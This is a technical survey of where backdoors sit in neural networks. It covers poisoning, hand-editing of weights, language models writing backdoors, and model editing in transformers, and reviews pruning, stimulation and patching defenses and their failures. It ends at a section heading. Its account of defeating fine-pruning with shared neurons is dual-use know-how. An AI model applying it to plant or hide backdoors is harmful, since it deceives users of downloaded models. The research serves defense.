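# How the Method of Inserting a Backdoor Affects Where It Sits in a Neural Network

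## Backdoors, ways of inserting them, and three measures of localization

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behavior in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, a rare word in a sentence or a burst of noise in a recording. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally, so testing it on ordinary inputs will not reveal the backdoor. Backdoors are a practical concern because most people who use large networks download them already trained or pay a company to train them.

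Any backdoor is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and experimenters have tried to find out how much of the network the backdoor takes up. The answer depends on how the backdoor was inserted and how its location is defined.

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained a network to classify US traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs, and added to the training set some images of stop signs with a small yellow square, labeled "speed limit". The resulting network averaged 89.3 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0 percent for a network trained without the altered images. It classified stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs 90.3 percent of the time. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The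 network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) measures this share over triggered test images in general, while *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) excludes inputs whose correct label is already the target. Including those inputs would give a network with no backdoor a score of about 10 percent when there are ten equally common classes. Wang and colleagues also count false positives, meaning clean inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. This helps detect a network that assigns every input to the target class, which would have a perfect attack success rate without responding to the trigger.

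### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers, and a layer consists of neurons, or units. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. For a whole layer,

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the list of outputs, or activations, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases and $\phi$ the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which outputs zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output equals zero. Other researchers use "dormant" for a neuron whose removal barely changes clean behavior, which is a different property, so the word needs a definition each time it comes up.

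Many of the image classifiers in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, and the outputs of one filter at all positions make up a channel. Every neuron in a channel shares the same filter, so experimenters usually remove whole channels. When Liu and colleagues describe pruning a neuron from such a layer, they mean deleting one channel.

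Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each one. A stack of blocks updates these vectors in turn. Each block contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward (MLP) layer, whose neurons each add a vector to that token's running vector. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes a way of interpreting the MLP layer as a store of keys and values. In this interpretation, the layer's first set of weights computes a key from the incoming vector, such as a key for a landmark's name, and its second set retrieves the matching value. People who edit facts or backdoors into language models rely on this interpretation.

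### Who chooses the weights

Surveys sort backdoor attacks in several ways. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) groups them by the stage at which the backdoor enters, from the dataset through the finished parameters to the moment of use. Reese and colleagues group them by whether they poison the data, alter the weights or alter the architecture. Grouping them by who or what determined which weights would change is more useful for studying where a backdoor sits.

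In data poisoning, the attacker chooses the trigger and the labels, but the training process determines which weights change. Gu and colleagues randomly selected a share of the training images, added copies with the trigger and the labels they wanted, and trained the network on the expanded set. Ordinary training measures the network's error over all the examples together and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Some attackers instead tamper with the training code, adding a term to the error that rewards the backdoor, but training still determines which weights change. If an experimenter then finds the backdoor concentrated in a few neurons, the concentration reflects how networks learn, at least with that architecture and data.

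An attacker who edits weights directly chooses where the backdoor sits. Hong and colleagues pointed out that planting a backdoor is a goal and poisoning is only one method of achieving it, and they demonstrated this by changing the weights of trained classifiers by hand. Because the attacker selects the neurons and sets their weights, later finding the backdoor in those neurons only confirms the attacker's choice. The same is true of a backdoor built as a separate small network. Gu and colleagues described this as the obvious design, in which a second network detects the trigger and a final merging layer lets it override the main network. They set it aside because the customer usually specifies the architecture, so they had to fit the trigger detector into weights that already served another purpose. An attacker who can add a subnetwork, or overwrite part of the existing network with one,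 avoids this problem and knows from the start where the backdoor is.

Direct editing no longer requires a person to choose which weights to change. Wang and colleagues gave general-purpose language models a target network's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The models picked the weights to edit without any examples from the task, and they could not run the target network while editing. Their choices are no better evidence about learning than a human attacker's would be, because the target network did not learn anything during the editing.

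In the model editing method that Reese and colleagues describe, the attacker picks an MLP layer, runs a few examples through the network to obtain the key for the trigger, and uses a short optimization to find a value that produces the wanted output. The attacker then uses a formula to write this key-value pair into the layer's weights. The attacker therefore chooses the layer, but the exact pattern of changes inside it follows from the formula and the keys the network already had.

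In other attacks, an optimizer, a procedure that searches for better weights step by step, works within limits set by the attacker. Hong and colleagues mention two such attacks. Garg and colleagues looked for a backdoor that required only small changes to the parameters, and Rakin and colleagues looked for a small number of parameters that would be enough if the attacker increased them by a lot. When the attacker caps the number of weights that can change, a small final number only reflects the cap. Which of the available weights the optimizer changed may still be informative.

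### Weight footprint

The most direct measure is the number of weights that differ between the network before and after the insertion. Wang and colleagues report the footprint this way, both as a count and as a share of all the values in the model.

The comparison requires an earlier version of the network without the backdoor. Reese's program trained many of its test networks from scratch, each from its own random starting weights, so they had no earlier version to subtract. When the program instead inserted a backdoor by further training a public model, the original was available and the weights had changed only slightly.

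A count of changed weights also treats all changes alike. A weight that changed by a millionth adds as much to the total as one that changed by ten, and a change that serves the ordinary task counts the same as one that serves the backdoor. In one language model that Wang and colleagues tested, further training on entirely clean data changed more than 99.99 percent of the weights. A large count therefore does not show that the backdoor is spread out. A small count is stronger evidence that the backdoor is localized, because whatever the insertion added must work through the changed weights, although those weights may rely on many parts of the network that were there before.

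The footprint also doesn't measure how complicated the change was. Suppose an editing method alters a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. The column and row contain 2,000 numbers in total, but the edit can change all million weights. Whether the edit is small or large therefore depends on whether one counts the numbers that specify it or the weights it changes.

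### Activation separation

An experimenter can also compare activations instead of weights, by running clean and triggered inputs through the finished network and recording how each neuron responds. Hong and colleagues fitted one bell curve to a neuron's activations on clean inputs and another to its activations on triggered inputs, then defined the neuron's separation as one minus the area where the curves overlap. Separation ranges from 0, when the curves are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. The bell curve is a rough fit for ReLU neurons, whose outputs are often exactly zero. Gu and colleagues simply compared average activations, which was enough to reveal neurons that fire only on triggered images.

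This requires the trigger but no earlier copy of the network. However, a neuron can perfectly separate inputs with the trigger from those without it and still contribute nothing to the backdoor. Hong and colleagues note that networks without backdoors contain neurons whose activity correlates with arbitrary-looking patterns in the input, and that the rest of the network makes little use of their activity. For example, a neuron that responds to yellow will respond to a yellow square whether or not the network has a backdoor. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution more generally that the presence of information in a network's activations does not settle what one may conclude from it.

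Reese and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to tell whether a language model's backdoor was active. When the clean examples contained nothing resembling the trigger, the probes did well even on the raw input vectors, before the network had computed anything, probably because they were just detecting the trigger. When the researchers added the trigger's last word to the clean examples as a decoy, the probes did no better than chance on the input vectors.

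The measure can also fail in the opposite direction. If the network represents the trigger through small shifts in many neurons, no single neuron will separate triggered inputs from clean ones well, though the group as a whole may distinguish them perfectly.

### Causal localization

Finding which components the backdoor needs requires intervening on them. Causal localization is the smallest set of components whose removal or replacement stops the backdoor.

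Pruning measures localization by removing neurons. Liu and colleagues recorded each neuron's average activation on clean inputs, then deleted neurons in order from least to most active while tracking clean accuracy and attack success. If the attack fails while clean accuracy holds, the deleted neurons included something the backdoor depended on. However, the number deleted is larger than the number that mattered, because by their account the first neurons deleted respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Pruning in a fixed order therefore gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest set of neurons whose removal disables the backdoor. Finding that set with certainty would require trying the combinations, and even 50 neurons have about a quadrillion subsets.

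Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second prompt twice, first unchanged and then with one saved activation pasted in. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. With a backdoor, the two inputs would be the same sentence with and without the trigger. Pasting an activation from the triggered run into the clean run tests whether the component is sufficient to set off the backdoor, while pasting from the clean run into the triggered run tests whether the component is necessary.

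Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these two tests can disagree. Suppose a backdoor has a two-word trigger, and a separate component detects each word while a third fires only if both detectors do. Silencing either detector stops the backdoor, so both count as necessary, but switching on one detector in a clean run does not trigger it. Now suppose that either detector is enough. Silencing one has no effect, because the other still triggers the backdoor, while switching on either one sets it off. An experimenter who ran only one of the tests would miss both detectors in one of these networks.

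Where one patches also affects how localized a backdoor appears. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces "Prize" from the two words. Patching in that neuron's activation alone restores the answer, because the activation already reflects what the head copied. A backdoor that seems to occupy a single late neuron may likewise depend on a long chain of earlier ones.

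Removing components can also give misleading results. Setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state it never enters in normal use, and that may be why the backdoor stops working. A component can look unimportant, too, if another compensates for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, reports that disabling one attention layer in a language model led another to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at roughly 70 percent of the lost effect, which would leave less than a third of the component's contribution visible. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), the opposition between such components already exists in the intact model, so "repair" may be the wrong word for part of the compensation. On both accounts, the drop after a deletion can understate the deleted component's contribution, which makes it harder to count the components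 involved.

The result may also depend on the test inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the set of components found for the same behavior.

### One unit or ten

A small example shows how far apart the three measures can be. Let $x$ be a signal that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not. One network has a single hidden unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and feeds the attacker's target class with an output weight of 10. Another has ten such units, each with an output weight of 1. Their scores for the target class are

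$$10 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \underbrace{\text{ReLU}(x) + \dots + \text{ReLU}(x)}_{\text{ten times}}$$

which are equal for every $x$. Say the backdoor works whenever the score exceeds 5.5. Both networks reach 10 on triggered inputs and 0 on clean ones, and no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

Causal localization is the number of units that must be removed to stop the attack. The one-unit network loses its backdoor at the first deletion. In the ten-unit network, each deletion lowers the score by 1, and the attack stops at the fifth, when the score drops from 6 to 5 and falls below the threshold of 5.5. Any five units will do, so 252 different sets are equally valid locations for the backdoor. Patching in the other direction gives a count of six for this network, because six units from the triggered run are needed to lift a clean run above 5.5. These counts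 also depend on the threshold. If the backdoor needed a score of 9.5, a single deletion would disable it in either network.

Activation separation is perfect for the single unit and for each of the ten. It would also be perfect for an eleventh unit that took $x$ as input and had an output weight of zero, although deleting that unit would not change the network's output.

Suppose each network has a million weights and the backdoor units were unconnected before the attacker set them up. The one-unit backdoor then has a footprint of two weights, one into the unit and one out of it, and the ten-unit backdoor has a footprint of twenty. If every weight off the path from the trigger to this score also shifts by 0.001, the footprint rises to a million in both networks, but the causal localization is still one unit for the one-unit backdoor and five for the ten-unit backdoor.

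*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) uses the same method for a benign purpose, to enlarge a trained network without changing what it computes. It copies a unit along with its incoming weights, then divides the outgoing weights by the number of copies. This can be done to many units in many layers, so for any network with a compact backdoor, there are wider networks that behave identically but have a more dispersed backdoor.

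Even within a single network, a behavior may not have a unique location. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They checked every possible subnetwork, which would be infeasible for a language model, and found many that reproduced the network's behavior without error.

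Training often includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large values. This penalty does not distinguish the one-unit network from the ten-unit network once the single unit's weights are rescaled. With an incoming weight of 1 per unit, the penalty is $1^2 + 10^2 = 101$ for the one-unit network and $10 \times (1^2 + 1^2) = 20$ for the ten-unit network. But giving the single unit incoming and outgoing weights of $\sqrt{10}$ each leaves its function unchanged and lowers its penalty to $10 + 10 = 20$.

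A backdoor's behavior, then, does not determine its location. In a poisoned network, the location could depend on the architecture, the starting weights, the mix of training examples or the path training happened to take. In an edited network, the backdoor could be in layer 17 simply because the attacker picked that layer. A report that a backdoor occupies three channels, one layer or a fiftieth of the weights therefore doesn't establish whether learning or the insertion method put it there.

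## Image classifiers trained on poisoned data

The idea of "backdoor neurons" goes back to Gu and colleagues, who searched their own poisoned networks for neurons that respond to the trigger.

### Neurons that fire only for the trigger

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images. Their network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. They added a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, to the bottom right corner of some training images and labeled each altered digit as the next one up. The trained network mislabeled more than 99 percent of digits with this trigger as intended. Its error on clean digits was 0.48 percent, against 0.50 percent for a network without the backdoor. When they plotted the first layer's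 filters, a few appeared to detect only the trigger.

The trigger in the digit network is easy for a filter to detect because it never moves and the corner where it appears is dark in every ordinary digit. In the traffic-sign network, the sticker appeared at many sizes and angles, and Gu and colleagues found no filters dedicated to it. They did find dedicated neurons in the last convolutional layer. Three groups of neurons had high average activations on triggered images and none on clean ones, while the other neurons' averages stayed the same. They guessed that the network assembles a detector over several layers, from edges and patches of color up to the whole sticker.

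Comparing average activations shows how strongly neurons respond to the trigger, but not whether they cause the errors. Gu and colleagues came closer to testing causation in a later experiment. They multiplied the incoming weights of the three groups by a constant, then retrained the fully connected layers on clean images of Swedish traffic signs. The new network classified 61.6 percent of triggered Swedish signs correctly with no multiplication, but only 30.8 percent with a factor of 100, so these neurons do carry the trigger's effect. Accuracy on clean Swedish signs also fell, from 74.9 to 59.4 percent. Increasing the weights would not have reduced clean accuracy if the neurons had responded only to the trigger, so at least some of the "dedicated" neurons also responded to clean signs, even if too weakly to show in the averages.

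### Pruning the last convolutional layer

Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on BadNets, based a defense on this observation. They reasoned that a network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have had spare capacity, so deleting the neurons that are dormant on clean inputs should also remove the backdoor. They tested this on three networks.

Liu and colleagues tested three backdoored networks. The first recognized faces, using a dataset of 100 images each of 1,283 people. They superimposed a particular pair of sunglasses on images of 180 randomly selected people and relabeled those images as one target person. The network reached 97.8 percent accuracy on clean images, and the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time. The second network recognized spoken digits, and a noise pattern was meant to make it report the next digit up. With 300 poisoned recordings added to 3,000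 clean ones, it reached 99 percent clean accuracy but only 77 percent attack success. The third classified traffic signs and was backdoored with a version of Gu and colleagues' attack in which a Post-it note leads to any wrong class. Since that attack has no single target, Liu and colleagues measured its success as the proportional loss of accuracy, which was 99.2 percent.

"Fine-Pruning" (Liu et al., 2018) pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network, starting with the neurons least active on clean inputs. The pruning had roughly three phases. The first neurons removed were idle, so neither clean accuracy nor attack success changed. The next were active only on inputs containing the trigger, and removing them reduced attack success without lowering clean accuracy. Further pruning removed neurons used to classify clean inputs, and clean accuracy fell.

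Attack success collapsed once Liu and colleagues had deleted 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons, depending on the network. In a 256-channel layer, such as those in the speech and traffic-sign networks, that would be 174 to 210 channels. This count includes idle channels, so it is only an upper bound on the size of the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when clean accuracy had fallen by about four percentage points. By then, attack success had fallen from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs. The backdoor may not have caused all of the remaining 35 percent, because any misclassified sign counts as a success in that attack, even if pruning caused the error.

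These results also do not show that the backdoor sits only in the last convolutional layer. Everything the later layers receive passes through that layer, so cutting the signal there would disable the backdoor even if an earlier layer began detecting the trigger.

Another of their experiments fits the idea of dormant backdoor neurons less well. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the networks, which means they briefly continued training them, using clean data. A neuron whose output is zero on every clean input receives no correction during fine-tuning, so its weights don't change. They argued that this is why fine-tuning alone fails to remove backdoors. It largely failed for traffic signs, where attack success fell only from 99 to 92 percent, and partly failed for speech, where it fell from 77 to 44 percent. But for faces it fell from 100 percent to zero, even though the face network was the one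 in which they had shown clear backdoor neurons. Either those neurons were sometimes active on clean faces, or fine-tuning changed something else that the backdoor relied on.

A backdoor also does not have to use separate neurons from the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues made the two share neurons by pruning a network before poisoning it and restoring the deleted neurons afterward.

### The same sunglasses with other training settings

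That attack was designed to defeat pruning, but Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, got a similar result from ordinary poisoned training. Garg had co-written both BadNets and *Fine-Pruning*, so this was partly a correction of earlier work. Veldanda and Garg pointed out that the backdoor neurons in *Fine-Pruning* came from networks trained with a single set of settings. They tried other learning rates, batch sizes, starting weights, optimizers and image preparation methods. In some of the resulting face recognition networks with the same sunglasses trigger, clean faces also activated the backdoor neurons.

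Fine-pruning, which prunes a network and then fine-tunes it, had reduced the sunglasses attack's success rate to zero in the earlier study. Here it lowered the rate only from 99.98 to 95.97 percent. Veldanda and Garg applied it to eight other networks.

| Trigger | Images | Attack success before (%) | After fine-pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Faces | 99.98 | 95.97 |
| Lipstick | Faces | 91.51 | 90.53 |
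| Post-it note | Traffic signs | 99.82 | 99.69 |
| Photo filter over the whole image | Traffic signs | 90.06 | 45.5 |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | Small photographs | 99.9 | 99.62 |
| Pattern, each digit relabeled as the next | Digits | 95.91 | 57.35 |
| Fixed noise, labels left correct | Digits | 100 | 14.68 |
| Lipstick / eyebrow / sunglasses, one shared target | Faces | 92.22 / 92.24 / 100 | 45.04 / 64.71 / 94.94 |
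| Lipstick / eyebrow / sunglasses, three targets | Faces | 91.51 / 91.39 / 100 | 52.36 / 82.34 / 0 |

The last row is the most informative about location because all three backdoors are in a single network, so they share its architecture, starting weights and optimizer. Fine-pruning removed the sunglasses backdoor completely but left the eyebrow backdoor mostly intact. Training settings therefore can't fully explain the difference, and something about the trigger or its target class matters too. When all three triggers had the same target class, fine-pruning left the sunglasses backdoor almost intact.

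Veldanda and Garg changed several settings at once and did not report which one changed the result for the sunglasses network. They were also searching for the most effective attacks, so their networks are not representative of what poisoned training usually produces.

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images first, so it will miss a backdoor that depends on a single neuron if that neuron is also active on clean images. High attack success after fine-pruning therefore undermines the claim that backdoor neurons are separate from the others, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor depends on one neuron or many.

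### Testing neurons one at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested neurons one at a time in *ABS*, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation. (This Liu is not the author of *Fine-Pruning*.) They ran a clean image through a network, held the other neurons in a layer at their observed activations, and raised or lowered one neuron's activation to see how the output changed. They considered a neuron suspicious if it pushed a single class far above the others, whatever the image.

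They keep the ten most suspicious neurons in the network. For each one, they search for an image pattern that activates the neuron strongly while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible, then stamp that pattern on other clean images. They call the neuron compromised if the percentage of these images that its pattern sends to the target class is within five points of the highest among the ten.

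They tested 177 backdoored networks, nearly all trained on poisoned data, with triggers that included colored patches, faint perturbations and photo filters. The average number of compromised neurons ranged from 2.0 for a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, to 6.0 for three of Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks. In the networks whose attackers had picked neurons before retraining, the averages were 7.0 and 8.0. A compromised neuron could have a very large effect. In one type of network, patterns built from compromised neurons raised the highest output score from about 10 to 113 on average, while patterns built from the other candidate neurons raised it from about 9 to 18.

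These figures are the best evidence that poisoned training produces backdoors a single neuron can set off, but they are weaker evidence of how many such neurons a network has. The count can't exceed ten, because Liu, Lee and colleagues examined only ten candidates in each network. The ranking also covers neurons in all layers, so five compromised neurons could each detect the trigger separately, or they could pass one signal from layer to layer. Finally, the reconstructed patterns often looked much like the real trigger, and stamping such a pattern on an image would also activate trigger neurons other than the one being tested.

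Even a network without a backdoor can contain such a neuron. In a few clean networks, the best reconstructed pattern made the network assign 80 percent of test images to one class. Some patterns resembled antlers and made the networks classify images as deer. Most deer photographs in the training set have antlers, so the networks had learned a feature that predicts its class nearly as well as a trigger does.

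Liu, Lee and colleagues also tried to prevent a single neuron from having so much influence. During poisoned training, they penalized uneven activations within a layer, or differences between a layer's activations on clean and triggered inputs. Attack success stayed at 100 percent, and they could still detect every backdoor from single neurons, but they had to examine the top 40 instead of the top ten.

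ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to set off a backdoor, as its developers acknowledged, and Veldanda and Garg built a network to violate that assumption. Its backdoor is triggered only when a yellow triangle and a red square appear together. ABS failed on this network. A single late neuron could, in principle, detect the combination by firing only when both shapes are present, and stimulating that neuron would then be enough. The failure suggests that training did not produce such a neuron, or at least not one that stood out. This result comes from one network, the only one of theirs that the released version of ABS could process.

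### Pruning across every layer

Stimulating a neuron tests whether it is sufficient to produce the backdoor behavior. The fullest measurements of whether neurons are necessary for that behavior come from Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They wanted to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger or assuming that the backdoor lies in the last convolutional layer.

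One method rescales each neuron's weights and bias by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. Suppose the weighted input to a dormant neuron is 1 and its bias is −1.2. The sum is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. If each can change by 40 percent, the input can rise to 1.4 and the bias to −0.72. The sum is then 0.68, and the neuron activates without the trigger. Backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones after these changes, and most of their errors assigned images to the attacker's target class. Poisoning had also made the target class larger than the others, but a clean network trained on equally unbalanced classes was no more sensitive to the changes than an ordinary clean network.

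Wu and Wang then searched for neurons whose removal would make the network resistant to such changes while preserving its accuracy on clean images. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 4,810 neurons by their count, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The triggers in the six attacks they tested included a checkerboard in the corner, a faint random pattern over the whole image, a wave pattern and triggers that vary from image to image. Before pruning, the attacks succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time. Pruning reduced this to below 1 percent for five attacks and about 4 percent for the sixth, and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

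For the checkerboard, Wu and Wang had to delete about 5 percent of the neurons, or 240, far more than the two to six in the stimulation experiments. The two results are compatible, because if any one of several neurons can set off a backdoor, a defender may have to delete many of them to stop it. Clean networks also contain sensitive neurons, so some of the pruned neurons have nothing to do with the backdoor, as Wu and Wang suspected.

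The results for the faint random pattern show that the number of neurons deleted is only a loose guide to the size of the backdoor. When the neurons were chosen using small permitted changes to the weights, deleting 159 left attack success at 65 percent, deleting 188 left it at 13 percent, and deleting 235 left it at 1 percent. When they were chosen using larger permitted changes and a longer search at each step, deleting 296 still left attack success at 31 percent.

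A cruder version of the search, stopped after 20 iterations, cut the checkerboard's attack success to 6.3 percent by deleting only 4 percent of the neurons, but clean accuracy fell to 86.7 percent. The smallest set of neurons whose deletion would disable the backdoor may be much smaller than any of these.

### Strong neurons or few neurons

Training produces such influential neurons because the trigger, though rare, predicts the attacker's label perfectly. Suppose a poisoned image of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit", and its ordinary features give "stop" a lead of 5 in the network's scores. The trigger must add at least 5 to the "speed limit" score to produce even a tie, and the remaining error on this example causes training to increase that contribution further. Clean images don't counteract the increase, because none contains the trigger. A smaller share of poisoned data weakens this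 upward pressure but doesn't reverse it.

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, concluded that trigger neurons must have much larger weights than others because they have to override the neurons for the true class. Their evidence came from the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input image, which measures how much the error would change if a pixel changed slightly. In networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the main pattern in these gradients resembled the trigger, whether the trigger was a single dot or a faint picture laid over the whole image. But by their formula, the gradient at a pixel is a sum over all active neurons that the pixel reaches, so one strong neuron and many weak ones can produce the same gradient.

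Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out a case exactly. Their data form two bell-shaped clouds of points. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one cloud by a distance $\alpha$ in the direction of the trigger and gives the shifted points the other label. The model has a linear part and one nonlinear neuron:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

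Here $u$ is the direction the neuron responds to and $\beta$ the strength of its response. On clean data, training sets $\beta$ to zero. When the neuron points at the trigger and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, a small amount of poison gives

$$\beta \approx -\pi\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,A^2$$

where $S$ measures how well separated the classes are and $A$ is the size of the trigger relative to the noise in the data. Poisoning has created a trigger detector that did not exist before. On a triggered input the detector contributes $\frac{\beta}{2}A^2$, which is proportional to $\pi A^4$, whereas the trigger's effect in a purely linear model is proportional to $\pi A^2$. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong against the nonlinear model, and ten times as strong against the linear one. In a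 test based on handwritten 3s and 8s with 1 percent poisoning, attack success was 97 percent with the nonlinear neuron and 15 percent without it.

The claim about large weights needs qualifying, because the formula shows that training has to make the product of trigger and weights large, not necessarily the weights alone. The detector's strength $\beta$ is proportional to the poisoned fraction, so it can be quite small. The effect on the output is still large because the trigger is strong and the neuron squares it. For very strong triggers, $\beta$ shrinks again, in proportion to $1/A^2$.

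Seddik and Seddik's model has one nonlinear neuron, so their results don't show how many neurons a larger network would use for a backdoor. They also mostly assume that this neuron's direction is aligned exactly with the trigger. When they trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 60 and 95 percent of the maximum.

To get from strong neurons to few neurons, the argument needs competition, in which a neuron that starts slightly ahead takes over the job. A simplified network shows when that happens. Let neuron $i$ receive the trigger through a weight $u_i$ and pass it to the target class through a weight $v_i$, and let training push the target's score up with force $g$. As long as the neuron is active,

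$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = g\,v_i \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = g\,u_i$$

Suppose both weights of one neuron start at 0.2, both weights of another start at 0.1, and all four grow at the same proportional rate. When the first neuron's weights reach 1, the second's are at 0.5, so the two contribute 1 and 0.25 to the score. The second neuron still contributes a fifth of the total. If many neurons started with similar weights, training would strengthen all of them.

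If each path has a third weight that starts at the same value as its other two, each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so larger weights grow disproportionately faster. When the stronger path's weights reach 1, the other path's weights are only one sixth, and it contributes 1/216. Depth can therefore concentrate the response to the trigger in one path when a shallow network would not. Real networks are more complicated because their paths share neurons and training on the ordinary task also changes the same weights. But the trigger is perfectly predictive with either two or three weights per path, and only the three-weight case ends with a single dominant path. Predictiveness implies a strong combined response, but whether a few neurons supply it depends on the rest of the network.

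Other measurements also reflect how strongly activations change more than how many neurons or channels change. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) found that backdoors shift the peak value of a channel's activation map more than its overall size. This is consistent with a strong response at one spot in the image, but that can happen in one channel or in fifty. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a search for the smallest change in a network's internal activations that pushes images into a given class. The attacker's target class needed the smallest change, which closely resembled the change the real trigger causes. Size here is the square root of the summed squares, so one neuron shifting by 1 counts the same as a hundred neurons shifting by 0.1 each.

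### Architecture, poisoning rate and starting weights

Wu and Wang also ran the clearest comparison between architectures. They trained two networks on the same poisoned set of MNIST digits, in which a tenth of the images had a square in the bottom right corner. One network had four layers, two of them convolutional, and the other had five fully connected layers. Both learned the backdoor almost perfectly.

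In the convolutional network, deleting two of the 48 channels reduced attack success from 99.99 to 0.43 percent and clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the fully connected network, Wu and Wang deleted 560 of 2,000 neurons, which reduced attack success to 1.9 percent and clean accuracy by more than four points. The data and the trigger were identical, so the difference must come from the networks, their training or the way the pruning search works on each.

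The number of neurons removed probably depends partly on the search method. Removing 560 neurons lowered clean accuracy by four points, which suggests that many of them were involved in ordinary classification. Within the convolutional network, too, the result depended on where Wu and Wang searched. When they pruned only its fully connected layer, deleting 150 of 512 neurons still left attack success at 4.4 percent and reduced clean accuracy to 92.5 percent. When they searched the whole network, they removed eight neurons, although removing two was enough.

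But the difference could plausibly be real. A convolutional layer has only a few filters, and each is applied across the whole image, so a single filter that responds to the square can carry the entire backdoor signal. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer has its own weights from the corner pixels. Those pixels are dark in ordinary digits, so these weights don't affect the ordinary task, and training on the poisoned examples can adjust them in hundreds of neurons at once. Wu and Wang conjectured that the neurons most closely tied to a simple trigger tend to be in early convolutional layers, which agrees with the dedicated filters Gu and colleagues saw in the first layer of their digit network. If so, a search confined to the last convolutional layer can overstate how many neurons the backdoor needs.

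The fully connected network also had the most layers, so even if depth's tendency to concentrate a signal played a part here, it was not the main influence.

The share of neurons that Wu and Wang had to prune also varied among larger networks. They removed the backdoor from both ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones. ResNet-18 needed about 5 percent of its neurons pruned, while MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of clean accuracy if they pruned more than that. A small network has few spare neurons, so the backdoor and the ordinary task are more likely to use the same ones.

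The effect of the poisoning rate on the backdoor's location is harder to determine. Liu, Lee and colleagues poisoned 1, 9 or 50 percent of the training data for most of their triggers, but they averaged the number of compromised neurons over all the networks of a given type. Seddik and Seddik varied both the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger, but they measured attack success rather than location.

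Starting weights pose a similar problem. Wu and Wang repeated their experiments five times with different random seeds, but they list only one clean accuracy and one attack success rate for each network before pruning, with no spread, so the seeds seem to have varied the pruning but not the poisoned training. Two networks that differ only in their starting weights could have backdoors in different channels, or in different numbers of channels, and averaging over five prunings of the same network would not reveal this.

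## Backdoors built by hand in a trained image classifier's weights

Hong and colleagues knew where their backdoors were because they had chosen the filters and neurons themselves. When training puts a backdoor into a network, researchers have to search for it afterward, and what they find depends partly on how they search. Hong and colleagues also trained poisoned networks for the same tasks, so we can compare how hand-placed and learned backdoors respond to the same test.

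### A path from the trigger to the target class

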